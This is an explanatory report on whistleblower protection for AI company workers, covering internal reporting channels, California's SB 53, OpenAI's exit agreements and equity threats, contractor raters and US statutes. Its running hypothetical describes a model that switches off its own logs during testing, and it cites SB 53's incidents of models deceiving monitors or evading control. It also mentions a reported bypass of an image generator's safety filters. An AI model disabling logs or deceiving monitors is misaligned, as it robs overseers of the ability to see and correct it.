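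Meta's whistleblowing policy did reasonably well on quality in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 assessment, but the institute said Meta undermines the policy by suppressing dissent, including by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former executive. Few employees will speak up, even under a good policy, if they have watched the company pursue someone who did.

The index does not grade Microsoft. The company has a public code of conduct and an online Integrity Portal that accepts anonymous reports. In November 2025, after employees protested the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud services, the company added an option to the portal for concerns about how it develops and deploys technology.

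Companies differ in how they cover contractors and former employees. OpenAI's policy applies to contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company, but it expressly protects former employees only in the European Union, where the law requires it. Elsewhere, a tester who uses the hotline just after resigning cannot be sure the policy still protects her. In the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, one company said it placed no limits on former staff or contractors, while another said both groups had fewer reporting channels than employees.

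None of the major developers publishes figures on how its internal reporting channel performs, according to *Call on AI Companies*, a post from AIWI's campaign. The number of reports would be hard to interpret by itself, because a low number could mean that staff have few concerns or that they are afraid to report them. More useful figures would be how many reports led to a product change, how many reporters chose to stay anonymous and how many later complained of retaliation.

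### California's anonymous channel

Since January 2026, SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has required "large frontier developers" to run an anonymous channel for raising concerns. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

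Outsiders can't always tell which companies meet the computing threshold, because few disclose how much computing power they use. In late January 2026, OpenAI was the only large frontier developer that the public could identify, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The law probably also covered Anthropic, which had already published a framework that it describes as its means of complying with SB 53.

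California's *SB 53* lets an employee use the company's internal reporting channel if she believes in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law's transparency rules. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

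The tester would struggle to link a few missing logs to harm on that scale. The second ground may suit her better, because SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the developer promised four weeks of testing in its framework and she got one, she can report a suspected violation without predicting a disaster.

The deadlines appear in section 1107.1(e) of the state's Labor Code, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig summarises in Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025):

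- The company must update the reporter every month on the status of its investigation and on what it has done in response.
- It must share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, but must leave out any officer or director whom the reporter accuses.

A company that must send monthly updates to someone it cannot identify needs a two-way messaging system. The quarterly rule also stops management from keeping every report from the board. But the law sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so a company could send "we are still looking into it" month after month. A report that arrives just after a quarterly summary might not reach the directors for almost three months, and the tester's model would have been on sale for most of that time.

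AIWI compared OpenAI's policy with these duties in January 2026. It found an anonymous channel and protection from retaliation, but no promise of monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, but an employee deciding whether to report would still want to know that she will get monthly updates.

The duty covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The tester qualifies, but a salesperson who saw the same results might not. AIWI notes that OpenAI does not restrict its own anonymous line to these employees.

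### Whether staff know and trust the channels

A reporting channel is of little use if employees don't know about it or expect using it to hurt them. *Call on AI Companies* reports that insiders interviewed by AIWI often did not know about their company's channels or did not trust them. Three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 similarly wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid. But the interviews cannot show what share of staff feel this way, because people who agree to speak to a whistleblowing charity probably have more complaints than most of their colleagues.

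AIWI has designed a survey with Coventry University on what stops employees of AI companies from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. It is for employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. Participants volunteer, answer anonymously and may skip any question, including which company they work for. To keep out impostors, AIWI asks about details that only people in these companies are likely to know. It plans to publish a report on the findings.

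Those choices protect participants but limit what can be concluded from the results. Employees with a grievance have more reason to volunteer, while frightened employees may avoid even an anonymous form. A company could get a more representative sample by surveying all its staff, though fewer of them might answer honestly.

Figures from finance suggest that distrust can be reasonable. In 2021, 75% of the insiders behind successful cases at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, had first reported inside their company. Yet people who first reported internally accounted for 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented, as AIWI notes. If both percentages described the same group of people, internal reporters would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the regulator:

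(95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25) ≈ 6.3

They describe different groups, so this is only a rough illustration. The likely reason for the gap is that a company can't punish an employee for a report it doesn't know about.

The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, therefore advises insiders to avoid internal channels in general, especially those run by company lawyers, whose duty is to the company and who need not pass a complaint to the government. This is sound advice for an accountant who discovers that her directors are committing fraud, but it suits the tester less well because her evidence is ambiguous and colleagues may be able to explain it. She also needs someone who can change the launch date within days, which a regulator may be unable to do. Consulting an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern, as AIWI itself recommends, would take her little time.

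In most of the whistleblower cases AIWI has studied, the insider reported internally first and went outside the company after that failed. This does not mean internal reports usually fail, because when a manager fixes the problem, there is rarely a public case to study.

### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, raised concerns through internal channels for three months. He did not work on the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, which used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model, but he tested it in his own time. Around the start of December 2023, he reported what he believed was a way around the model's safety filters. By his account, Microsoft told him to take the matter to OpenAI.

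When he heard nothing back, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3. He said Microsoft's legal department then demanded that he delete it, and he did. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and to the attorney general of Washington state. OpenAI said publicly that it had investigated his report immediately and found that the technique did not bypass its safety systems.

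Jones kept testing Copilot Designer and found that harmless-looking or political prompts could produce teenagers with assault rifles, violent scenes about abortion and sexualised images of women. He asked Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards. Failing that, he wanted the company to warn users and give the Android app a mature rating, because the app store listed it as suitable for everyone.

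On 6 March 2024 Jones published letters to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. He told the commission that he had repeatedly urged Microsoft to withdraw the product and that it had declined. He asked the board for an independent review of how the company handled reports of AI incidents. Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had robust internal channels, which it encouraged them to use. It did not say in its reply what had happened to his reports in those channels.

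Two days later the American broadcaster CNBC found that Copilot Designer was blocking several of the prompts in his examples, including "pro choice" and "four twenty", a reference to cannabis. It also blocked requests for images of children with assault rifles. Microsoft said it was continuously monitoring the system and strengthening its filters. Other problems remained. The prompt "car accident", for example, could still produce violent images.

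Microsoft blocked prompts from his examples within two days of the letters, after three months of internal reports. The timing strongly suggests that publicity brought about these changes, but it doesn't show that he was right about everything. OpenAI rejected his original claim about DALL-E 3, and blocking individual phrases is a much smaller change than withdrawing the product.

Jones knew whom to tell and did so, but the people who received his reports either lacked the authority to withdraw the product or did not think he had shown that they should. It made matters worse that OpenAI made the model and Microsoft sold the product, because each could look to the other for part of the solution. Jones did have an advantage that the tester lacks, because Copilot Designer was already public and a journalist could enter his prompts and see the results without any confidential documents.

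### Why contractors are worse placed

Developers rely on large numbers of people they do not employ. Data workers write sample answers, label harmful material and rate what a model produces. Many work for a staffing or outsourcing firm, and some for a subcontractor of that firm.

In the misconduct section of its policy, OpenAI tells its extended workforce to report to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. The employer then informs OpenAI "as appropriate". This makes sense for a quarrel between two of an outsourcing firm's employees, but it works badly for concerns about a dangerous model, because the firm cannot inspect or change the model and may not want to annoy an important client. The exceptions should cover many serious cases, and contractors may also use OpenAI's hotline, but they have to know about these options.

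A data worker also sees very little of the system. Suppose a rater gets 40 answers to medical questions in a shift and finds six of them dangerous. He doesn't know whether they come from a test version, whether a filter will catch them before they reach customers or whether 50 other raters have flagged the same fault. His employer can truthfully reply that he hasn't seen the whole system. But he may be the only person who has read those six answers, and if every rater assumes somebody else has noticed the pattern, nobody will report it.

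Raters of Google's AI products ran into some of these problems. Ed Stackhouse worked for Appen, a company that supplied raters to Google. In May 2023 he wrote to Congress that raters had so little time for each task that Bard, Google's chatbot, could become a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. Raters had about three minutes for some tasks, even when they had to check a long answer on an unfamiliar subject.

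Within weeks, Appen dismissed Stackhouse and five other raters, who said the company cited business conditions. The Alphabet Workers Union, which represented them, took the case to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces the right to organise. Google replied that it respected the raters' right to organise and that Appen was responsible for its employees' working conditions, including their tasks and any changes to their employment.

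Appen may have dismissed the six workers because of the letter, because of their campaign for better pay, or, as it claimed, for business reasons. That uncertainty is itself a problem for a contractor with a safety concern. A client can reduce an order, and the supplier can then cut jobs, without either of them mentioning the complaint.

A similar dispute followed two years later at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by the Japanese group Hitachi. Its raters, many with advanced degrees, worked on Google's Gemini chatbot and on AI Overviews, the summaries above search results. In September 2025 Wired reported that more than 200 of them had lost their jobs in at least two rounds of cuts the month before, during a dispute over pay and conditions. One rater said he asked for a reason and heard only that the project was ramping down. Two workers complained to the labor board that the company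 had dismissed them unfairly, one after raising the issue of pay and the other after speaking up for himself and his colleagues.

GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions, and that Google audited its suppliers against a code of conduct. It also told the Guardian that month that ratings were one of many measures it combined to assess how well its systems worked, and that they did not directly affect its models. If so, one rater's mistake on a rushed task should do little damage. But if deadlines rush thousands of raters in the same way, their errors may all skew the ratings the same way, and combining the ratings will not remove that bias.

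The GlobalLogic raters complained mostly about pay and job security, so the cuts are weak evidence of retaliation over product safety. They are better evidence that raters who do raise safety concerns have little protection, because Google can refer them to the supplier, and the supplier can tell them that their project has ended.

Outside evaluators, who also answer to another employer, have a comparable problem, although many have more expertise and better access to the model. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) points out that they are well placed to notice if a developer reports their results selectively. But if an evaluator speaks up, the developer can end the partnership without dismissing anyone, and the evaluator's colleagues lose their access too.

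A developer could remove some of these obstacles at fairly low cost. It could put a link to its own anonymous hotline on the page where raters work, so that reports bypass the supplier, and let raters attach the task's ID number. The developer's engineers could then look up which version of the model produced the answer and how often other raters had flagged the same fault. The rater could report the problem without knowing its full extent or copying anything confidential.

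## Confidentiality agreements, non-disparagement clauses and equity

If the tester's report gets nowhere and she resigns, her contracts will largely decide what she can say afterwards. She probably signed a confidentiality agreement when she joined, and the company may ask her to sign more papers on her way out. Press reports tend to call all such papers "NDAs", short for non-disclosure agreements, but they can contain three quite different terms:

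- A confidentiality agreement forbids her to share the company's non-public information. She can't reveal that the model switched off its logs, but she can say that one week is too short to test any model.
- A non-disparagement clause forbids her to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts. If the company itself announces that it tested the model for a week, she still can't call that reckless.
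- An equity term gives the company power over her shares. It may let the company cancel shares she has already earned or stop her from selling them.

AI developers have unusual power over their staff because they pay them largely in shares. An employee's shares vest (become fully hers) gradually, but she can't sell them on a stock market while the company is private. She has to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy shares from staff. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out US$14 billion. If the company shuts an employee out of tender offers, she still owns her vested shares but may have no way to sell them.

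The terms are much stronger together. Under a confidentiality agreement alone, the tester could still publish her opinion of the company. A non-disparagement clause prohibits that too, but the company would normally have to sue her to enforce it, which would draw attention to her criticism. If the company also controls her shares, it can withhold them instead, and she would have to find a lawyer and go to court.

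Silent departures can also mislead outsiders. Suppose each person who leaves an unsafe company and is free to criticise it publicly has an independent 20% chance of doing so. The chance that ten such people all leave without criticising it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so ten silent departures would be somewhat reassuring. If all ten have signed a non-disparagement clause, their silence is no evidence either way, but outsiders can take this into account only if they know about the clause.

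### OpenAI's exit papers

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, according to the article, which Futurism quotes.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026).

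Vox found that most former employees signed, and documents it published the following week help explain why. In two cases, the exit papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to review them, and OpenAI replied that it needed a signature within the seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing could affect their equity. A third rejected the first agreement and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped telling him that it could cancel his shares and instead told him that he couldn't take part in future tender offers unless he signed.

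Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

The leaked documents made these apologies harder to accept. In April 2023 Altman had signed incorporation papers for the company that handled OpenAI's equity. They let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion" and decide who could sell in a tender offer. Kwon had signed a letter that gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested units. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* takes the documents as a sign that Altman did know, though he may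 have signed without reading every passage or knowing how his staff used the papers. Either way, the documents show that the problem went well beyond a badly worded exit form.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from theirs, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports. The exceptions were former staff whom the company had also promised not to disparage. A spokesperson said OpenAI was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now", according to NBC Los Angeles.

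OpenAI changed course within a week of the first article. Kwon said the team had already known about the provision for a month, so publicity probably forced the change. The reversal did not release anyone from confidentiality. OpenAI also did not promise that former employees could keep selling at the same price in tender offers, saying only that they had historically been able to and that it didn't expect this to change.

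Even if OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity, the threat could keep people quiet. Someone with $2 million in vested shares who sees a 20% chance of losing them for speaking out faces an expected loss of $400,000. An employee who takes the threat seriously may never criticise the company, in which case OpenAI never has to decide whether to carry it out.

OpenAI later converted its profit participation units, an unusual substitute for shares, into standard equity in October 2025 and began using restricted stock units in January 2026 (*Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation*, National Law Review, 2026). Staff at a private company still need a buyer for their equity, whatever form it takes. The company's hold over them would weaken if it went public, because they could eventually sell without its help.

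### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI (11) and Google DeepMind (two) published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven, including Kokotajlo, gave their names. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

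The signatories wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
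3. It will allow staff to raise such concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

A company with nothing to hide gives up very little by dropping its non-disparagement clauses. Letting staff publish confidential information is a much bigger concession, and the signatories limited it. They agreed that staff should start with an anonymous process once an adequate one exists, and should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. But somebody has to decide whether the process was adequate and whether it failed. If Compliance closed the tester's report because the executives had already read her results, it would reject her claim that the process had failed and say that she had lost the argument in a process that worked.

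The letter contained few specific allegations, a gap that the technology newsletter Platformer discussed in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Confidentiality agreements may explain the gap, since anyone who described a failed test could have breached one. But people with only general worries might have written much the same letter, so it is better evidence about the agreements than about the safety of any particular model.

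### The complaint to the SEC

The next challenge to OpenAI's contracts went to the SEC, the US financial regulator. On 1 July 2024, a letter on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers asked its chair, Gary Gensler, to act against agreements that discourage staff or investors from approaching regulators. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, the letter referred to a formal complaint the whistleblowers had recently filed. The letter also asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's earlier agreements and review the company's efforts to fix them. *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, calls the contracts illegal because they kept staff from taking safety concerns to federal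 regulators.

Chuck Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, then asked Altman whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms. He also asked how often employees had sought the company's permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had agreed. If staff have to ask first, the company learns of every report before the government does and can prepare for it or refuse permission.

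No SEC penalty against OpenAI over the agreements has become public. That doesn't settle whether the agreements were lawful, because the SEC can close an inquiry, or decide not to open one, without announcing it.

### Rules that override the contracts

American law generally lets adults sign away their rights. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that courts sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but that she can't count on this when she decides whether to speak. Three written rules give her more certainty.

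The complaint relied on the SEC's Rule 21F-17(a), which bars any person, including a private company, from impeding someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. A company can break the rule by imposing a silencing agreement, even if it never enforces the agreement. Sayidali and colleagues consider this essential. They cite a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, that sweeping agreements deter employees who don't know the agreements are unenforceable.

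The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which led to an $18 million penalty. In May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from whistleblowing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). But the rule depends on the SEC's willingness to enforce it, and the agency's new enforcement actions of all kinds fell by 27% to 313 in the 2025 fiscal year, the lowest number in a decade, the law firm Paul, Weiss reports.

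Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The immunity, set out in section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code, covers contractors as well as employees. It applies to liability under trade-secret law, so a company might still try to sue for breach of contract.

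California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from adopting or enforcing a contract that prevents covered employees, such as the tester, from making the disclosures the law protects. Like the SEC's rule, it prohibits the contract itself, so an employee doesn't have to speak first and hope that a court will side with her. The ban also applies to frontier developers whose revenue is too low for the law to require them to run an anonymous reporting channel.

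| Rule | Who may receive the information | What it must concern | Where the rule stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | SEC staff | A possible securities violation | Other regulators, the press, and dangers unrelated to securities law |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | A federal, state or local official, or a lawyer, in confidence | A suspected violation of law | Dangers that break no law, and disclosure to the press or a safety group |
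| SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law's transparency rules | Contractors, staff outside safety roles, the press and safety groups |

A rushed test could become a securities violation if the tester's company told investors that it tests every model for four weeks. If the company's published safety framework makes the same promise, breaking it may also violate SB 53. The tester could then give the logs to the attorney general as evidence, with immunity under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. If the company made neither promise, she probably couldn't rely on any of these rules.

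None of the three rules gives her a general right to criticise the company in public. A former employee who signs a non-disparagement clause and then calls the launch reckless on a podcast, using only published facts, would need another defence.

Pending federal bills would protect AI whistleblowers from retaliation, but Sayidali and colleagues doubt that the bills' wording clearly covers the cancellation of equity. A court might consider the value of a private company's shares too speculative to compensate. They propose adding a sentence that names equity clawbacks as unlawful retaliation.

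### What the companies can fairly ask for

AI developers have good reasons to keep secrets. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could obtain a rival's methods or model weights by hiring one of its engineers. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research. Some secrecy also benefits the public, since disclosures can help attackers, including foreign governments.

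Open debate inside the company also needs confidentiality. A researcher who expects to see her messages in a newspaper may stop writing down half-formed worries, and managers may respond to leaks by limiting who can read test results. Fewer colleagues would then be able to notice a problem such as the logging failure. OpenAI made a related argument when it defended dismissing Korbak and his two colleagues, saying that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

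These arguments support confidentiality agreements but do little to justify non-disparagement clauses, because criticism based on public facts doesn't reveal secrets or colleagues' private messages. A non-disparagement clause can be fair when two sides settle a dispute, each promises not to disparage the other, and the employee gets something extra for her promise. OpenAI's agreement, however, offered departing staff only what they had already earned. Cancelling shares is also a poor way to protect secrets, since a company can already sue over a stolen trade secret and have a court decide whether one was stolen.

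Staff who discover that their employer hid a lifelong non-disparagement clause in its exit papers have less reason to trust its promises about internal reporting.

### Sharing a redacted document

Suppose that before she resigns, the tester writes two pages about the logging failure. She removes the model's name, the prompts and anything about how the model works. She emails the pages to an outside safety group to ask whether it has seen the same fault elsewhere.

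People have reportedly lost their jobs over similar acts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 over alleged leaks, later said the company let him go after he shared a safety document with outside researchers (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*).

The tester's two pages don't disparage anyone, and they may no longer contain a trade secret, because a competitor could learn almost nothing from them. But they contain non-public information, so she has probably breached her confidentiality agreement. None of the three rules clearly excuses her, because she gave the pages to a private safety group rather than to a regulator, her lawyer or her superior.

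Commenting on the 2026 dismissals, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations. He added that such disclosures "probably shouldn't be" protected, but that this didn't make the dismissals right (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

There is a good case for Bullock's view. The tester alone decides which details are sensitive, and she may misjudge them. A sentence about which monitoring tool missed the fault might be worthless to a competitor but useful to an attacker. The safety group may also have weaker security than her employer. A law that protected such disclosures would have to define a safety group narrowly enough that a competitor couldn't set one up to collect secrets.

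But the group may know far more about this kind of failure than a state attorney general's office does. If it recognises the fault as harmless, she can drop the matter without accusing anyone. The "Right to Warn" letter would probably support her disclosure, since it calls for staff to be free to consult independent experts as long as trade secrets stay protected. Oddly, under current law she could lose her job for sending specialists a version of the logs with almost everything removed, but she would have immunity under trade-secret law if she suspected the company of breaking the law and sent the complete logs to the attorney general in confidence.

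A developer could avoid much of this conflict by approving a few outside groups in advance and having them sign confidentiality agreements. A member of its security team could check each redacted document within, say, two working days. If the company refused, it would have to give written reasons, which the tester could show to a regulator. Without this arrangement, the tester would do better to ask the group a general question, such as whether other models have switched off their own logs, and to take the details of her trials to a lawyer.

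## Legal protection in the United States

In nearly every American state, an employer may dismiss a worker at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. Whistleblower statutes forbid some reasons, but each has its own limits. Whether one protects the tester depends on who she is, what she is reporting, who will receive the report and what she believes.

The belief requirement is usually the easiest to meet. Most of these statutes use the reasonable-belief test, so a mistaken report still qualifies if someone with the same knowledge could have believed it. Suppose the tester reports that her company skipped a test of whether the model can help people make biological weapons, but an outside firm had run the test a week earlier. The law would still protect her if nobody had told her and the records she could see showed no test. It probably wouldn't if she had read the firm's results before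 reporting.

### California's general law

Several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects whistleblowers in every industry. An employee can report to a government agency, someone with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She must have reasonable cause to believe her information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. The protection applies even if reporting problems is part of her job, as it is for a product tester.

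In 2023 the California Supreme Court made the section more useful for internal reports. A nightclub owner had dismissed a bartender after she complained to him that he hadn't paid her for three shifts. A lower court held that she had disclosed nothing, because the owner already knew. The Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* that a report counts as a disclosure even if the recipient already knows about the violation. An AI company therefore can't defend itself by saying that its executives had already read the tester's results.

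Section 1102.5 doesn't cover people who are genuinely self-employed, but California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company proves otherwise, so labeling someone a contractor in an agreement doesn't settle the matter. The report must also concern lawbreaking, which is a more serious limit for AI. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out this limit in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, though they consider the section the most important existing protection for whistleblowers at frontier companies.

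### What SB 53 adds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects some reports of danger even if nobody has broken a law. The protections are in a new chapter of the Labor Code that begins at section 1107. They apply to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but one who reports to a superior, the state attorney general or a federal authority needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the bill's transparency rules or created a catastrophic danger.

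Passing the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, does not by itself make a risk catastrophic. The risk must also be foreseeable and material, and the model must do one of three things in the single incident that causes the harm:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or
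- evade the control of its developer or user.

A chatbot whose medical advice gradually killed 60 patients in different hospitals would not qualify, because the deaths wouldn't come from a single incident and the model would have done none of these things. The logging failure the tester saw is closer to qualifying, since a model that switches off its own logs may be evading control, but odd results in a few trials still don't connect the failure to harm on that scale.

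The transparency rules require large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. They also require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. These incidents include a model using deception to get around its developer's monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the developer designed the test to provoke that behaviour. If the company decides without good reason that the logging failure doesn't qualify and doesn't report it, the tester can report a suspected violation.

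SB 53 is a state statute, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of it by the developer, even if they fall outside SB 53's narrow definition of a covered employee. For example, a salesperson who learns that the company skipped a promised test is protected when reporting it. But neither statute protects a salesperson who reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

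Employers must tell staff about these rights. Greenberg Traurig notes that they can do so in an annual written notice that employees must acknowledge. An employee who wins a case can recover her lawyers' fees, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. This helps because few people who have just lost their jobs can afford a long lawsuit.

### Securities law

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected shareholder fraud, certain other frauds, or breaches of SEC rules. Staff of public companies with AI products may qualify, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* points out. To be protected, they must report to a federal agency, a member of Congress, or someone inside the company with the authority to act. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled against two Boeing auditors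 who had spoken to a Seattle newspaper, because the Act doesn't protect disclosures to the press.

Sarbanes-Oxley protects some contractors' employees whom California's laws do not cover. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department's narrow readings of the Act led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, often because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the public company. Congress extended the Act to subsidiaries in 2010. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Act also protects employees of a public company's private contractors. The contractors in that case managed mutual funds that had no employees of their own.

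A data worker who rates answers for Google through an outsourcing firm could try to use that ruling, because Google's parent company is public. But the worker would have to suspect fraud against shareholders, and someone who sees 40 answers in a shift is unlikely to know what the company has told its investors.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers better remedies than Sarbanes-Oxley but protects fewer people. Under Dodd-Frank, an employee can sue in federal court without first going to the Labor Department, usually has six years to do so, and can recover double back pay. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, she has to complain to the Labor Department first, within 180 days, and can recover only what she lost.

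In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that employees can use the Dodd-Frank provision only if they have reported to the SEC, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who has. Digital Realty, which owns data centres, dismissed Paul Somers, a vice president, after he told senior management about suspected securities violations. He sued under Dodd-Frank, but he had no claim because he had not reported anything to the SEC. He had also missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint.

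An employee who wants to start with her manager, as De George recommends, faces an awkward choice. If her concern involves securities law, she has no Dodd-Frank protection until she also reports it to the SEC. She can tell both on the same day, but then her manager has no chance to fix the problem before the SEC learns of it.

### Dangers that break no law

Most of these protections depend on a suspected violation of law, but many AI dangers involve no violation. Bullock and Arnold describe an imaginary company whose routine evaluation shows that users can get its new model to plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Because competitors are releasing new models, the company releases its own with added safeguards that its staff think users can easily get around, and it misrepresents the test results in public. When they published the example in June 2025, it was far from certain that the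 company's conduct would have broken any law. An employee fired for telling a government agency might have had no way to contest her dismissal.

SB 53 has since closed part of that gap. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the lie about the tests could now be a violation if the danger was large enough. If the company instead described its weak safeguards honestly and released the model anyway, it might break no law. Only staff in safety roles could then report the danger, and only if it met the catastrophic threshold. The attacks in the example cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, well below $1 billion, but they also cripple infrastructure and might injure enough people to meet the threshold.

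The general whistleblower laws of New York and Illinois protect reports of some dangerous activities even if they are legal. Since 2022, section 740 of New York's Labor Law has protected reports of an activity that the worker reasonably believes "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It also covers former employees and self-employed contractors. Workers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, but there are exceptions, such as when the danger is imminent and serious. Illinois added a similar ground for protection to its Whistleblower Act in January 2025.

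These general laws probably matter more to a tester in either state than the new frontier laws do. New York's legislature dropped a whistleblower section from its frontier law, the RAISE Act, before passing it in June 2025, but section 740 provides much of the same protection. A tester in Illinois can report a danger under the general act without relying on SB 315, that state's frontier law.

Another exception in federal law, section 4712 of title 41 of the US Code, protects employees of federal contractors and subcontractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report it to an inspector general, a member of Congress or a manager responsible for investigating misconduct, among others. Several AI developers sell to the government, so their staff may have more protection than they realise, especially if the danger concerns a model the government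 uses.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Congress has often filled gaps in whistleblower protection one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* groups the pending bill with earlier laws, including those for nuclear energy in 1978 and later for airlines. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties.

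US Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report to a supervisor, a colleague whom they reasonably believe can act, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or a member of Congress. The bill protects three kinds of report:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology;
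- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI; and
- a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

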